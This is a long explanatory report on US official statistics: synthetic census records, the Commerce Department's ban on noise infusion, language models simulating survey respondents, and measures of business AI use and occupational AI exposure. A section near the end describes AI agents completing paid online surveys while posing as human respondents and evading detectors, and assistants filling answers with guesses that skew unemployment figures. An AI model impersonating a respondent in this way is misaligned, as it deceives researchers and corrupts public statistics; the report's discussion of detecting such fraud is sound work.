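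For the others, the researchers compared conclusions, classing each result as a significant positive effect, a significant negative effect or no significant effect at the usual 5% level. The public file gave the same conclusion as the internal data 94% of the time, and the synthetic data did so 90% of the time. Out of roughly 1,400 results, that is about 84 wrong conclusions with the public file and 140 with the synthetic data. The researchers call the drop in agreement small, though it means two thirds more errors.

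The measure ignores the size of an effect. If a degree raises earnings by 40% in the real data and by 15% in the synthetic data, the two count as agreeing as long as both effects are significant. The measure can also count a chance difference as a disagreement. If an effect in the internal data is 2.0 standard errors from zero, just past the threshold of 1.96, it would be significant in only about half of new samples drawn from a perfect model. Some of the 140 disagreements are probably of this kind, and the 90% figure does not distinguish them from relationships the model failed to preserve.

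The team tested confidentiality by simulating an intruder who matches the unprotected survey records to government or commercial files with names, then checking which households the intruder had identified correctly. For Alabama, North Dakota and Pennsylvania, it built the synthetic data twice, with and without those households in the training data. In both versions, most of the households had a similar synthetic record somewhere in their state, and the share with one differed by no more than 1.1 percentage points between versions. Within the smaller areas used for the public file, most had no similar record, and the share with one differed by no more than 2.5 points.

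An intruder who finds a synthetic household resembling a real one therefore learns little about whether the real one took part in the survey. But these results are averages, and a very unusual household could be more exposed than the average household. The test also covers only one kind of attack, while differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal.

### Rerunning the analysis on real data

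In the slides that accompany their paper, Freiman and colleagues say the synthetic records are meant to help researchers develop analyses for validation. A researcher would write and test a program on the synthetic file and send it to the Census Bureau, which would run it on a lightly altered version of the real data and return the results. The Bureau does not propose that anyone publish findings from synthetic records alone.

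The Bureau has to protect those results too. Suppose a researcher asks for the average income of 500 people and gets $50,000, then repeats the request without one of them and gets $49,900. The total incomes are $25,000,000 and $24,900,100, so the missing person earns the difference, $99,900. A reviewer might notice two such requests from one person, but an automatic service with thousands of users needs a general safeguard. *Automated Synthetic Data Validation* (Habib, Pires and colleagues), a joint paper by the research contractor MITRE and the Census Bureau, proposes adding noise to the results.

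Validation is the Bureau's main response to researchers who distrust synthetic data because some relationships vanish from it. Validation catches false findings, which fail when the Bureau reruns the analysis on the confidential data, but it does much less to catch relationships missing from the synthetic file. A researcher who sees no link between disability and poverty has little reason to submit the program, so the error goes uncorrected. The Bureau could reduce this problem by publishing the list of relationships in its model, or by encouraging users to submit analyses planned in advance, regardless of the synthetic results.

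Users would also depend on the Bureau's staff and budget for every final result. Researchers who need the full records now apply to work in secure research data centers, which users worry smaller institutions cannot afford. A validation service could be easier to access than those centers, but harder to access than a file anyone can download.

The remaining argument for synthetic records is that the existing public file is getting worse. The Bureau already groups the file's values, caps high ones and alters others, and Freiman and colleagues expect it to do this more as methods of identifying people improve. They also cite a 2024 study by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which concluded that synthetic data are a viable path.

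### What the order forbids

The order, DAO 216-26, applies to all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the figures for gross domestic product. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) divides privacy methods into three categories:

- **Coarsening** is the preferred method for every product.
- **Suppression** is a last resort, for cases where the law rules out coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usefulness of the product.
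- **Noise infusion** is forbidden for every product. The definition is "modifying a dataset by adding random values, or noise, to certain entries."

The order does not mention synthetic data, swapping or differential privacy. The definition clearly covers the noise in the 2020 census but fits a fully synthetic file poorly, because such a file has no original entries to add noise to. An older Census Bureau standard, archived in 2012, lists data swapping, synthetic data and noise infusion as separate techniques.

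The Census Bureau has nevertheless read the order broadly. Its August post, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), counts both record swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion. According to Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026), more detailed guidance dated July 31, known as DS025, still lets the Bureau use synthetic data for imputation, small-area models, simulations and the code that researchers write for a validation service, but not as the final protection for a published product. Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, defended counting swapping as noise infusion by pointing to about 20 years of academic usage.

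This line produces some odd results. A program may draw an income at random from similar people to fill in a blank answer, but not to replace an answer that someone gave. The Bureau's model-based poverty estimates for counties and school districts continue unchanged because, its leaders said, users always understood them to be imprecise. Probabilistic rounding also remains legal outside the 2030 census if the Bureau approves it for the product. This method might round a count of 12 down to 10 with a probability of 60% and up to 15 with a probability of 40%, so the published number contains a random error, much as it would with added noise.

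The order leaves only part of the prototype for the American Community Survey clearly usable. Researchers could still use its synthetic records to write code, as its developers intended. But the validation service was to run that code on altered data, and Habib and colleagues would add noise to the results. If the Bureau treats validated results as its own statistics, the order forbids these methods. The Bureau might instead treat the results like papers from the research data centers, which may use other privacy methods if they state that the views are the author's own.

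Because of that exemption, the public could find a detailed, noise-protected estimate for a small county in a Bureau economist's working paper while the official table is blank for the same county.

### The case for the ban, and the objections

The Census Bureau's stated reason is that noise had raised concerns about less accurate and trustworthy statistics. George Cook, its acting director, told a statistical conference on August 2 that the order meant the Bureau would "disseminate more or less what it's collected." Officials there added that noise is hard to explain to users, and that the Office of Management and Budget had repeatedly raised concerns about it. Readers can see when a cell is blank or ages are grouped, but they can't tell by looking at a number whether it contains noise.

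Noise is harder to explain than a blank cell, but the claim that it is less accurate than rounding is weaker. Rounding counts to the nearest 10 gives an average error of 2.5 and never more than 5. Noise with an ε of 0.5 gives an average error of 2, though the error exceeds 5 about 8% of the time. Rounding is therefore not clearly more accurate, and it comes with no guarantee of privacy, although it looks more honest because everyone knows the last digit is missing. The banned methods also differ in transparency. The Bureau published the algorithm behind the 2020 noise and files showing its effect on earlier data, but it released nothing comparable for swapping.

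Five associations of data users quickly opposed the order, arguing in PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that it would mean less privacy, less usable data or both. In August, APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) rejected the idea that the ban would guarantee more accurate data. One Census Bureau employee called the policy "cataclysmic" and, if it stayed, "the end of a lot of our data production," according to NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). The Bureau's leaders have since said they will not discontinue any product because of the order.

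Privacy researchers object on different grounds. Cynthia Dwork, a pioneer of differential privacy, and other leading computer scientists published a protest on Scott Aaronson's blog. In his introduction, Aaronson wrote that the order would ban "essentially all modern techniques" for protecting large datasets. Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the rules move toward those of the 1980 census. The Bureau had shown, by simulating attacks on its own tables, that the old methods no longer protect people well enough. Its leaders acknowledged in August that AI tools create new ways to identify people and make the risk harder to model.

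Critics are right that there is a choice between less privacy and less data, but it affects some statistics more than others. Most of the main economic indicators already relied on suppression and will barely change. The 2030 census faces the largest problem because it tries to count everyone and publishes figures for single city blocks. The last noise-free file for redrawing electoral districts dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures only for some areas. The Bureau plans to publish test products in 2027 so that users can judge the new methods.

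### The American Community Survey since August

The order's first visible effect was to delay the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, the only source of local figures on most of its 40-odd topics, which include income, language and housing costs. In the three previous years, the Census Bureau had published the results in the first half of September. On August 4 it announced that it could not yet set a date because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. On September 4, more than 100 organizations wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the delay, in a letter published by The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users.

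The results came out on October 29, about seven weeks late. CTData, a Connecticut organization that helps people use public data, compared a sample of tables containing small counts with the same tables for 2021 to 2024. It found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had published less.

This is reassuring about the amount of data, but the annual results cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few simpler tables, where the risk of identifying someone is lowest. If the Bureau stopped using noise without publishing less, users also need to know what now protects the people in the tables. The old noise may have been unnecessary for places of this size, or the risk of identification may have risen. Only the Bureau can test this, because doing so requires the real records.

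The five-year figures, which combine five annual surveys to reach small towns and neighborhoods, are a harder test. On December 4 the Census Bureau said that it was working toward releasing them in January 2027. They will not show the full effect, because the Bureau is changing its methods one survey year at a time:

| Five-year file | Years under the old methods | Years under the new methods |
|---|---|---|
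| 2021–2025 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022–2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 2023–2027 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024–2028 | 1 | 4 |
| 2025–2029 | 0 | 5 |

Phasing in the new methods avoids a sudden break in the series but makes their effect harder to see. If a small county's poverty rate changes during the transition, users will not know how much of the change comes from the new methods. The Bureau could help by processing one past year's data with both the old and new methods and publishing the differences, as far as confidentiality allows.

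### Who chooses the method

Under the 2024 regulation on statistical independence, the Census Bureau decides its own methods and the content of its products. The Commerce Department's order removes some of those methods. Whether the order breaks the regulation depends on whether privacy protection counts as policy or technique.

The department's defenders have a point, because statistical theory cannot determine how much risk of identification is worth accepting for a better map of poverty. Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, argues that the Bureau's staff had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy decision. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, also described this balance as "inherently a policy decision." On this view, the order returned the choice to officials who answer to voters.

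The order puts accuracy first but sets no acceptable level of risk, which the Bureau says it will assess case by case. It does fix the list of permitted techniques. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that at least three people in the audience objected to this, because a department may decide that accuracy matters most but the choice of method belongs to the agency's experts. A department that wanted to set policy could have stated the highest risk it would accept and let statisticians find the most accurate method within that limit, which for some products might have been adding noise.

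A change of this size also warranted more procedure. A department order requires no public notice or comment, and Bureau officials offered anecdotes but no systematic evidence for this order. It also requires the directors of both agencies to work with the department's lawyers on a legal evaluation of each product before release. That is reasonable if the lawyers only interpret confidentiality law, but if they can delay a table's release, it comes close to the outside clearance that the regulation forbids.

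Politics may have played a part. America First Legal, a group co-founded by the White House aide Stephen Miller, had already sued over the noise in the 2020 census, according to 404 Media. Jarosz and colleagues report that leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity. A privacy specialist who blogs as Ted says it is an open secret that political operatives used to reconstruct individual records from census tables to draw favorable districts, and that the 2020 noise prevented this. None of this shows that anyone has altered a figure, but a government can also benefit from deciding which figures exist, and suppression gives it more of those decisions. Outsiders can see that a cell is blank but cannot check whether confidentiality required it.

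The regulation offers a modest remedy. Inspectors general can begin compliance reviews on December 10, and the order is an obvious candidate for one. But the findings would go to, among others, the chief statistician, who works at the Office of Management and Budget, which had pressed the Census Bureau about noise.

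## Language models in place of survey respondents

The Census Bureau's synthetic records come from a model fitted to real people's answers. Some researchers and companies go further and produce survey answers without asking anyone. They give a language model a short description of a person, such as a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican, and have it answer a questionnaire as that person. They repeat this for thousands of descriptions, called personas, and add up the answers as a pollster would. The result, often called a silicon sample, could replace a survey, enlarge a small one or test a questionnaire before real people see it.

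Argyle and colleagues drew attention to the idea in 2023 by giving GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, profiles taken from an American election survey. The simulated answers to a set of political questions were related to each other in much the same way as the real ones, as Wang (2026) recounts in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*.

Companies now sell simulated survey respondents. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) describes Pollitics, a "virtual polling" service that builds its personas from national statistical offices' population figures. Simile, a startup that sells simulated users, raised $200 million this year at a valuation of $2 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Necessary for What?* (2026). The market research association Esomar has issued guidance for buyers, as *Answering the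 persona, not the person* (2026) notes.

No statistical office appears to publish figures that use language models in place of survey respondents. The closest plan is in *Reimagining the Survey Development Process as an AI/Human Collaboration*, where Census Bureau researchers Beatty and Ellis propose using AI personas to test draft questions. The personas would "supplement (not replace)" human testers, particularly when people with certain characteristics are hard to find. But models may be worst at imitating those people. In Singapore, simulated answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas than for Malays aged 35 to 44, according to *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026).

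Testing questions is still the safest use, because a mistake leads to a poor draft that someone can correct rather than a wrong published figure. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) tested models on 20 deliberately flawed questions, and the best setup found 75% of the problems with few false alarms. A task force of AAPOR, the survey researchers' association, sees particularly serious risks in using simulated answers for anything beyond clearly labeled pretesting, pilot work and exploration (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, 2026). It wants every survey that uses AI to state how many of its respondents were human.

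### Averages, spread and groups

Simulated samples are most accurate for averages. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that, in an earlier test by the polling firm Verasight, simulated results came within four percentage points of real ones on frequently asked political questions. That may be good enough to explore public opinion, but four points is about the size of the US unemployment rate. Simulating more people would not reduce the error, because it comes from bias rather than chance.

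A model can also get the average right when its estimates for the groups are wrong, because the errors cancel, as Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model that estimates 70% and 30% gets the average of 50% right but shows a gap of 40 points between the parties instead of 20.

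Models do exaggerate this gap. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The table shows results for one survey, in which 622 people answered 14 questions on topics such as climate and veterans' care. A value of 1 would match the real respondents.

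| Compared with real respondents | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 7.56 |

People in the simulated public follow their party on everything. GPT-6.1-Sol, the more advanced model, did worse on every measure, though it answered all 14 questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) also found overly consistent opinions across 28 models, and *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models reduce the variety in seven survey datasets to a few simple types.

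The usual remedies weaken the excess correlations by making the models answer more randomly, but the same persona then gives different answers when asked again. With these remedies, Qwen's answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent as those of real people asked again ten days later, and a simulated panel showed about twice as much opinion change as the real one. Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona fixed, random departures from its party's line. That worked better, but they also adjusted the answers to match each party's results in a real survey with the same questions, so the method still needs a survey.

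Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared people's full sets of answers instead of single questions. They measured how far each real respondent's 100 answers were from those of the most similar simulated person, and divided this by the distance expected between real people. A score of 1 is ideal. On the US part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer independently from the real totals, with no link between one person's answers, scored 1.16, and a simple statistical model of how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04. These two methods had the advantage of using the real answers, but an office with a past survey would also have real answers to use.

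The spread of answers matters for economic questions as well. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) reports that Dalloul and Pfeifer tested five models against surveys of expected inflation. The models matched the average to within one percentage point. But 44% to 70% of real respondents gave answers more than three points away from the most common one, and almost none of the simulated respondents did. A central bank relying on the simulated answers would have found almost no households that expected high inflation.

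Personas may add little. Prolific, which recruits survey participants, found that simulating individuals from their demographics tripled the error compared with asking a model for the overall result, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. Prolific and Verasight both sell access to real respondents, so they have an interest in such results, but the academic tests support these findings.

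Models predict survey answers best when given much more information about each person. Hou and Wang describe an experiment by Park and colleagues with 1,052 American adults. Given only demographics, the models correctly predicted 60.4% of people's answers to a long-running social survey. Given interviews and other survey answers, they correctly predicted 72.8%. People asked twice gave the same answers 79.5% of the time, so the models came fairly close to the practical limit. However, this method required interviewing all 1,052 people first.

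### Why matching past surveys is not enough

Statistical offices mainly publish figures to show what has changed. A model can match past surveys very well without being able to do this. Suppose it has learned last year's unemployment rates for four equally large groups and repeats them this year:

| Education | Last year's survey | This year's survey | Model, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% |
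| High school diploma | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Some college | 4.0% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| College degree | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Average | 4.6% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The model missed the entire rise in unemployment, but its figures still have a correlation of 0.999 with this year's survey, which would count as excellent in a validation study. The correlation is high because the differences between groups are much larger than the changes over time.

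The same problem appears in comparisons between countries. Wang simulated answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey for 30 countries. Adding the country's name to a persona raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, while further personal details gave no consistent gain. The models seem to rely on a general expectation about each country, which would become outdated if opinion there changed. Averaging the real results of neighboring countries, without AI, estimated the national averages more accurately. Wang used two small, older models, so newer ones might do better, but even a larger model would need information about what had changed.

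Researchers can give the model current information in the prompt. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) did this at the Bank of England with GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021. They had it answer the Bank's household survey for late 2022 and early 2023, when UK inflation was near its peak. The simulated averages tracked the real survey, though the match for individuals was weak. But the prompt for February 2023 gave recent inflation rates for food (17%), restaurants (9.8%), energy (88%) and everything else (5%). Weighted by their shares of the price index, these average 9.9%, close to the official rate of 9.2%. The ONS had collected the prices behind these rates, and without them the model would have had no information on current inflation.

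*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to the work of a statistical office. It had 13 language models predict households' answers to six US surveys, including the Current Population Survey, from each household's background and earlier answers. Compared with repeating the household's last answer, the best of the models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, reduced errors on numeric questions by 12%, while XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Statistics Canada has tried on crops, reduced them by 19%. The language models did no worse on data released after their training ended, so they were probably not recalling published results. This is the best evidence that models can handle new periods, but every prompt also included recent official figures for unemployment and inflation.

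The models were weakest on movements in and out of work. Only half of the unemployed people in the test were still unemployed a month later, but three leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of them. They also missed every person who left the labor force. The test asked for one answer per person, and the most likely answer was often that the person would stay unemployed. Filling in missing survey answers with the most likely value causes the same problem. Models can also overstate how people react. When asked about a permanent 10% rise in income, the median household said it would spend or donate 5% of the extra money, but the leading models predicted 30% to 40%.

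Replacing the model would create another false change. In the survey that Bang and colleagues simulated, an office that switched from Qwen to GPT-6.1-Sol would have reported that the gap between the parties had grown by a fifth.

### Correcting the answers with real interviews

The best defense of the method keeps the survey and uses the model to make its estimates more precise. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested this on 83 questions, 37 about opinions and 46 about health. They predicted answers for more than three million people in the American Community Survey, which did not ask those questions, and for the people in a smaller survey that did. They then corrected the average prediction by the model's average error in the smaller survey, as in the difference estimator for crop yields.

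If the predictions are on the right scale and explain a share R² of the variation in answers, the result is as precise as a survey with this many interviews:

effective interviews = real interviews / (1 − R²)

Predictions that explain 10% of the variation therefore improve precision as much as about 11% more interviews would. The table shows the average gains for estimating an overall average or percentage. The last column shows how many interviews the survey could drop without losing precision.

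| Survey | Respondents | Source of predictions | Gain | Interviews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, 2017 | 78,132 | Machine learning on past surveys | 12.2% | 8,500 |
| Health, 2017 | 78,132 | Best language model | 2.6% | 2,000 |
| Opinions, 2022 | 3,544 | Machine learning on past surveys | 7.5% | 250 |
| Opinions, 2022 | 3,544 | Best language model | 2.8% | 100 |

These savings are small, and an office would probably save less in practice because the weights of official surveys already use some of the same information. A survey also asks many questions, so cutting interviews by the average gain would make estimates for the least predictable questions less precise. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes dividing a fixed number of interviews among questions before the survey begins, which would help if different people can answer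 different questions.

Language models are more useful for a new question, when there are no past answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rate their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as those of a conventional program trained on 1,000 responses. But poor predictions can make an estimate less precise than one based on the survey alone. Hou and Wang report that the tuned corrections tested by Krsteski and colleagues improved precision by at most as much as about 14% more interviews would, and that the untuned version was worse than not using the model.

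The correction also lets an office measure change, because a shift that the model misses appears as a larger average error among the real respondents. That information comes entirely from the interviews, so an office that cuts too many will struggle to detect the change.

As with the crop estimates, the correction does not remove the bias from people who refuse to answer. It could reduce that bias indirectly if the office used the savings to reach reluctant households.

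### AI agents that answer real surveys

Language models can also answer surveys without the researchers' knowledge. Someone may paste a question into a chatbot and copy the reply, or have an AI agent open the questionnaire and complete it. Paid online surveys are an obvious target, since one person could collect many payments.

The usual checks on survey responses were designed to catch careless people. For example, a survey might include a question that tells the reader to choose a particular answer, which an inattentive person will miss. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) finds that such checks may no longer reliably separate people from machines. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested AI-text detectors on three real surveys. The detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little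 better than guessing against agents that imitated a whole respondent. Records of how the respondent completed the survey helped. Combining several such signs scored 0.14 higher on average than the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In experiments reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for humans. The paper recommends telling respondents clearly whether they may use AI, asking whether they did, and recording keystrokes. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) examined four real datasets and concluded that automatic detectors have limits, so people still need to inspect suspicious answers.

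An office should be careful about deleting the answers that a detector flags. Suppose AI agents complete 2% of 40,000 online questionnaires, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the genuine ones. It would flag 720 agents and 1,960 people, so deleting every flagged answer would remove more real respondents than fake ones. The office would also lose any group whose behavior looked unusual to the detector, such as people who use a screen reader. Telephoning the flagged households, and some unflagged ones, would be better.

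Official surveys are less exposed to organized fraud than open panels, where people sign up to answer surveys for money. Someone who controls a thousand agents can try to register a thousand accounts with an open panel. A statistical office that draws its sample from a list of addresses chooses whom to invite, and can send each household a code that works once. If it invites one household in 3,000, a fraudster would need access to about 3,000 addresses to expect a single invitation. This protection depends on the office keeping its codes secure. There doesn't seem to be a published study that measures the difference in exposure.

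An address list cannot show who is at the keyboard. A household that was properly selected may still let an AI assistant fill in the form. The assistant might report accurately if it has the right information, but it might also fill gaps with the most common answer. Suppose the true unemployment rate is 5%, and a share of people in the labor force use assistants that always report a job:

| Share using such an assistant | Published unemployment rate |
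|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00% |
| 5% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 4.50% |

If the share of AI-generated responses rose from 5% to 10% in a year, published unemployment would fall by a quarter of a percentage point even if no one found work. A constant share would distort the measured trend much less, so a statistical office needs to track how the share changes over time as well as estimate its level.

Language models answering in place of respondents are a practical concern for the ONS and the Bureau of Labor Statistics as they move their labor force surveys online. Most of the questions have fixed answers, which leave little text for a detector to analyze. If a language model fills in a typed answer, such as a job title, the ONS's Survey Assist tool, which also uses a language model, could end up asking it for more detail.

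Both offices could interview a small random sample of online households again, by telephone or in person, and compare the answers. Some answers would differ because the method or the household's circumstances had changed, but a growing gap would be a warning sign of AI use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has proposed a side-by-side trial, which could reveal AI use while the trial lasts but not any later increase, so the bureau would need to keep a smaller version running.

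## Official figures about AI use and AI's effect on jobs

When a language model answers a survey in someone's place, it distorts figures on subjects such as unemployment. Governments also need figures about AI itself, especially how many businesses use it and whether people lose their jobs because of it. In the United States, the best-known of these figures comes from a single survey question, which the government has reworded twice.

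### One question, three wordings

The Census Bureau asks the question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It divides about 1.2 million businesses with employees into six panels and sends the questionnaire to one panel every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) compares the successive wordings of the question. The rates in the table come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

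| The business used, in the last two weeks | Period | First rate | Last rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to September 2025 | 3.7% | about 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to early October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI" in any of its business functions | Since mid-October 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The Census Bureau made its first wording narrow because it wanted to capture significant use, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* calls the wording "confusing econ-speak", because a software company may not know whether it produces goods, and a firm that uses AI only in finance or customer service could truthfully answer no. The criticism is fair, though Ramp sells payment cards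 to businesses and publishes a rival measure.

The rate rose by about seven points in the two months when the second wording came in. It had been growing by about a third of a point a month, so real growth explains less than one point of the jump. The new wording accounts for the rest, which is about as much as the rate had risen in the previous two years. An office can measure such an effect by asking a random half of its sample each version of the question, but the two published series do not overlap. No single conversion factor can join them, because reported use rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services but from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing.

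The Census Bureau says that it adopted the third wording because of an executive order. The president signed the order, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", on September 29, 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines "Super Intelligence" by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. In the industry, however, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so a shop owner who drafts emails with a chatbot could reasonably deny using it. But the new question mentions the old name and gives longer, more practical examples, which may make such denials less likely.

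The effect of the new wording looks small so far. The two panels that received it reported rates 2.4 and 2.6 points higher than they had 12 weeks earlier. The four panels before them, which were still asked about AI, had gained between 2.1 and 3.2 points over the same interval. The precedent is worrying, because OMB's 2024 regulation leaves the content of statistics to the statistical offices, yet a president was able to change the wording of a survey question about a technology his government promotes.

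The latest rate, 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, has other weaknesses. About 20,000 businesses answer each time, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points. But only about 10% of the businesses approached respond, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and the bureau still classes the survey as experimental. If 12% of businesses that use AI responded, compared with 9% of other businesses, a true rate of 20% would be measured as 25%. The U.S. Census Bureau weights responses to adjust for nonresponse, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, but only by traits it knows, such as size or industry.

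Late in 2025, about a tenth of respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. If that share still holds, the rate of AI use among respondents could be from 25% to 35%. Still, most businesses seem to understand the question well enough to predict their own answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. From June to early November, the actual rate rose from 20.6% to 25.0%.

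### Why other surveys report 41% or 78%

Allen compares the Census Bureau's rate with results from two other surveys from late 2025. Respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey are individuals, and respondents to the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty are senior executives.

| Survey | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses using AI in any function | 18% |
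| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers using it every day in the last week | 12% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose employer uses any AI | 78% |

Part of the gap comes from weighting. The Census Bureau's headline rate gives every business equal weight, while the executives' survey weights each firm by its number of employees. Large firms are rare, but they employ most workers and use AI more. The next table combines Allen's shares of firms and jobs with Willison's averages of the Census rates up to October 2026.

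| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 27% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 10% | 34% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56% | 41% |

Counting every firm equally gives a rate of about 23%. Weighting the same answers by jobs gives about 34%.

The Census data suggest that such differences in samples and weighting are not the main reason the surveys disagree, though Allen thinks they probably are. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighting by employment raises the bureau's rate from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' 78%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from who answers and what they count. Executives may know more about their firm than whoever opens the Census Bureau's form, but may also feel pressure to report that they use AI. Businesses may still read the Census question as meaning only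 serious use. As Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) points out, some people also use software that contains AI without knowing it.

Payment records don't rely on people's memories. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. Ramp's earlier figure was 46.6%. But such data cover only businesses whose payments the collector can see, and they include unused subscriptions and miss the use of free tools.

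These surveys could all be right. A regulator estimating how many firms a new rule would affect needs the Census rate, while one estimating how many workers might come into contact with AI needs the others. But a yes-or-no question is a poor guide to how much a firm depends on AI. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) also covers what percentage of staff use AI and how often.

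### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics rates occupations

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began to sort occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do their tasks or how much people already use it for them. According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (BLS, 2026), the agency combined five sources rather than rating the occupations itself. Language models did some or all of the rating in four of those sources.

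| Source | What it measures | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | How closely AI's abilities match those an occupation needs | Paid online workers |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could greatly speed up each task | Human experts and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Whether a language model could do each task | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic's usage data | Which tasks appear in conversations with Claude | Claude |
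| Microsoft's usage data | Which work activities appear in conversations with Copilot | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |

BLS converts each source's scores into percentile ranks, estimates the missing ones and uses clustering to group similar occupations into categories. Ranks make sources with different scales comparable, but they discard the overall level of exposure. If AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation's rank would change, so a law that applied to "highly exposed" occupations would cover about the same number of them however capable AI became.

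BLS warns that a category does not predict adoption, productivity or the replacement of workers, and does not distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that does their job. The first three sources are based on what AI could do in mid-2023 or earlier, so that information was at least three years old on publication. They also treat a job as a list of separate tasks, but a model that can write a lawyer's letters may save little time if the lawyer still has to interview the client and check every line.

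### When a language model judges language models

GPT-4's ratings of whether a language model could speed up a task are an AI's judgments about AI, and are not based on timing workers with and without its help. If the model overestimates what it can do in accounting, accountants look more exposed, and there are no observations of accountants to correct the error. A newer model is not an independent check, because it has probably learned from published research on exposure, including the earlier scores. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between several independent experts. BLS adds that the results depend on the particular model and prompt.

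Each of the two usage sources records what people really asked, but covers only one company's customers, who may be early adopters. A model from the company or its partner sorts the conversations into tasks, and outsiders cannot see most of the conversations. An AI company also has a commercial interest in showing that its product is useful for many kinds of work.

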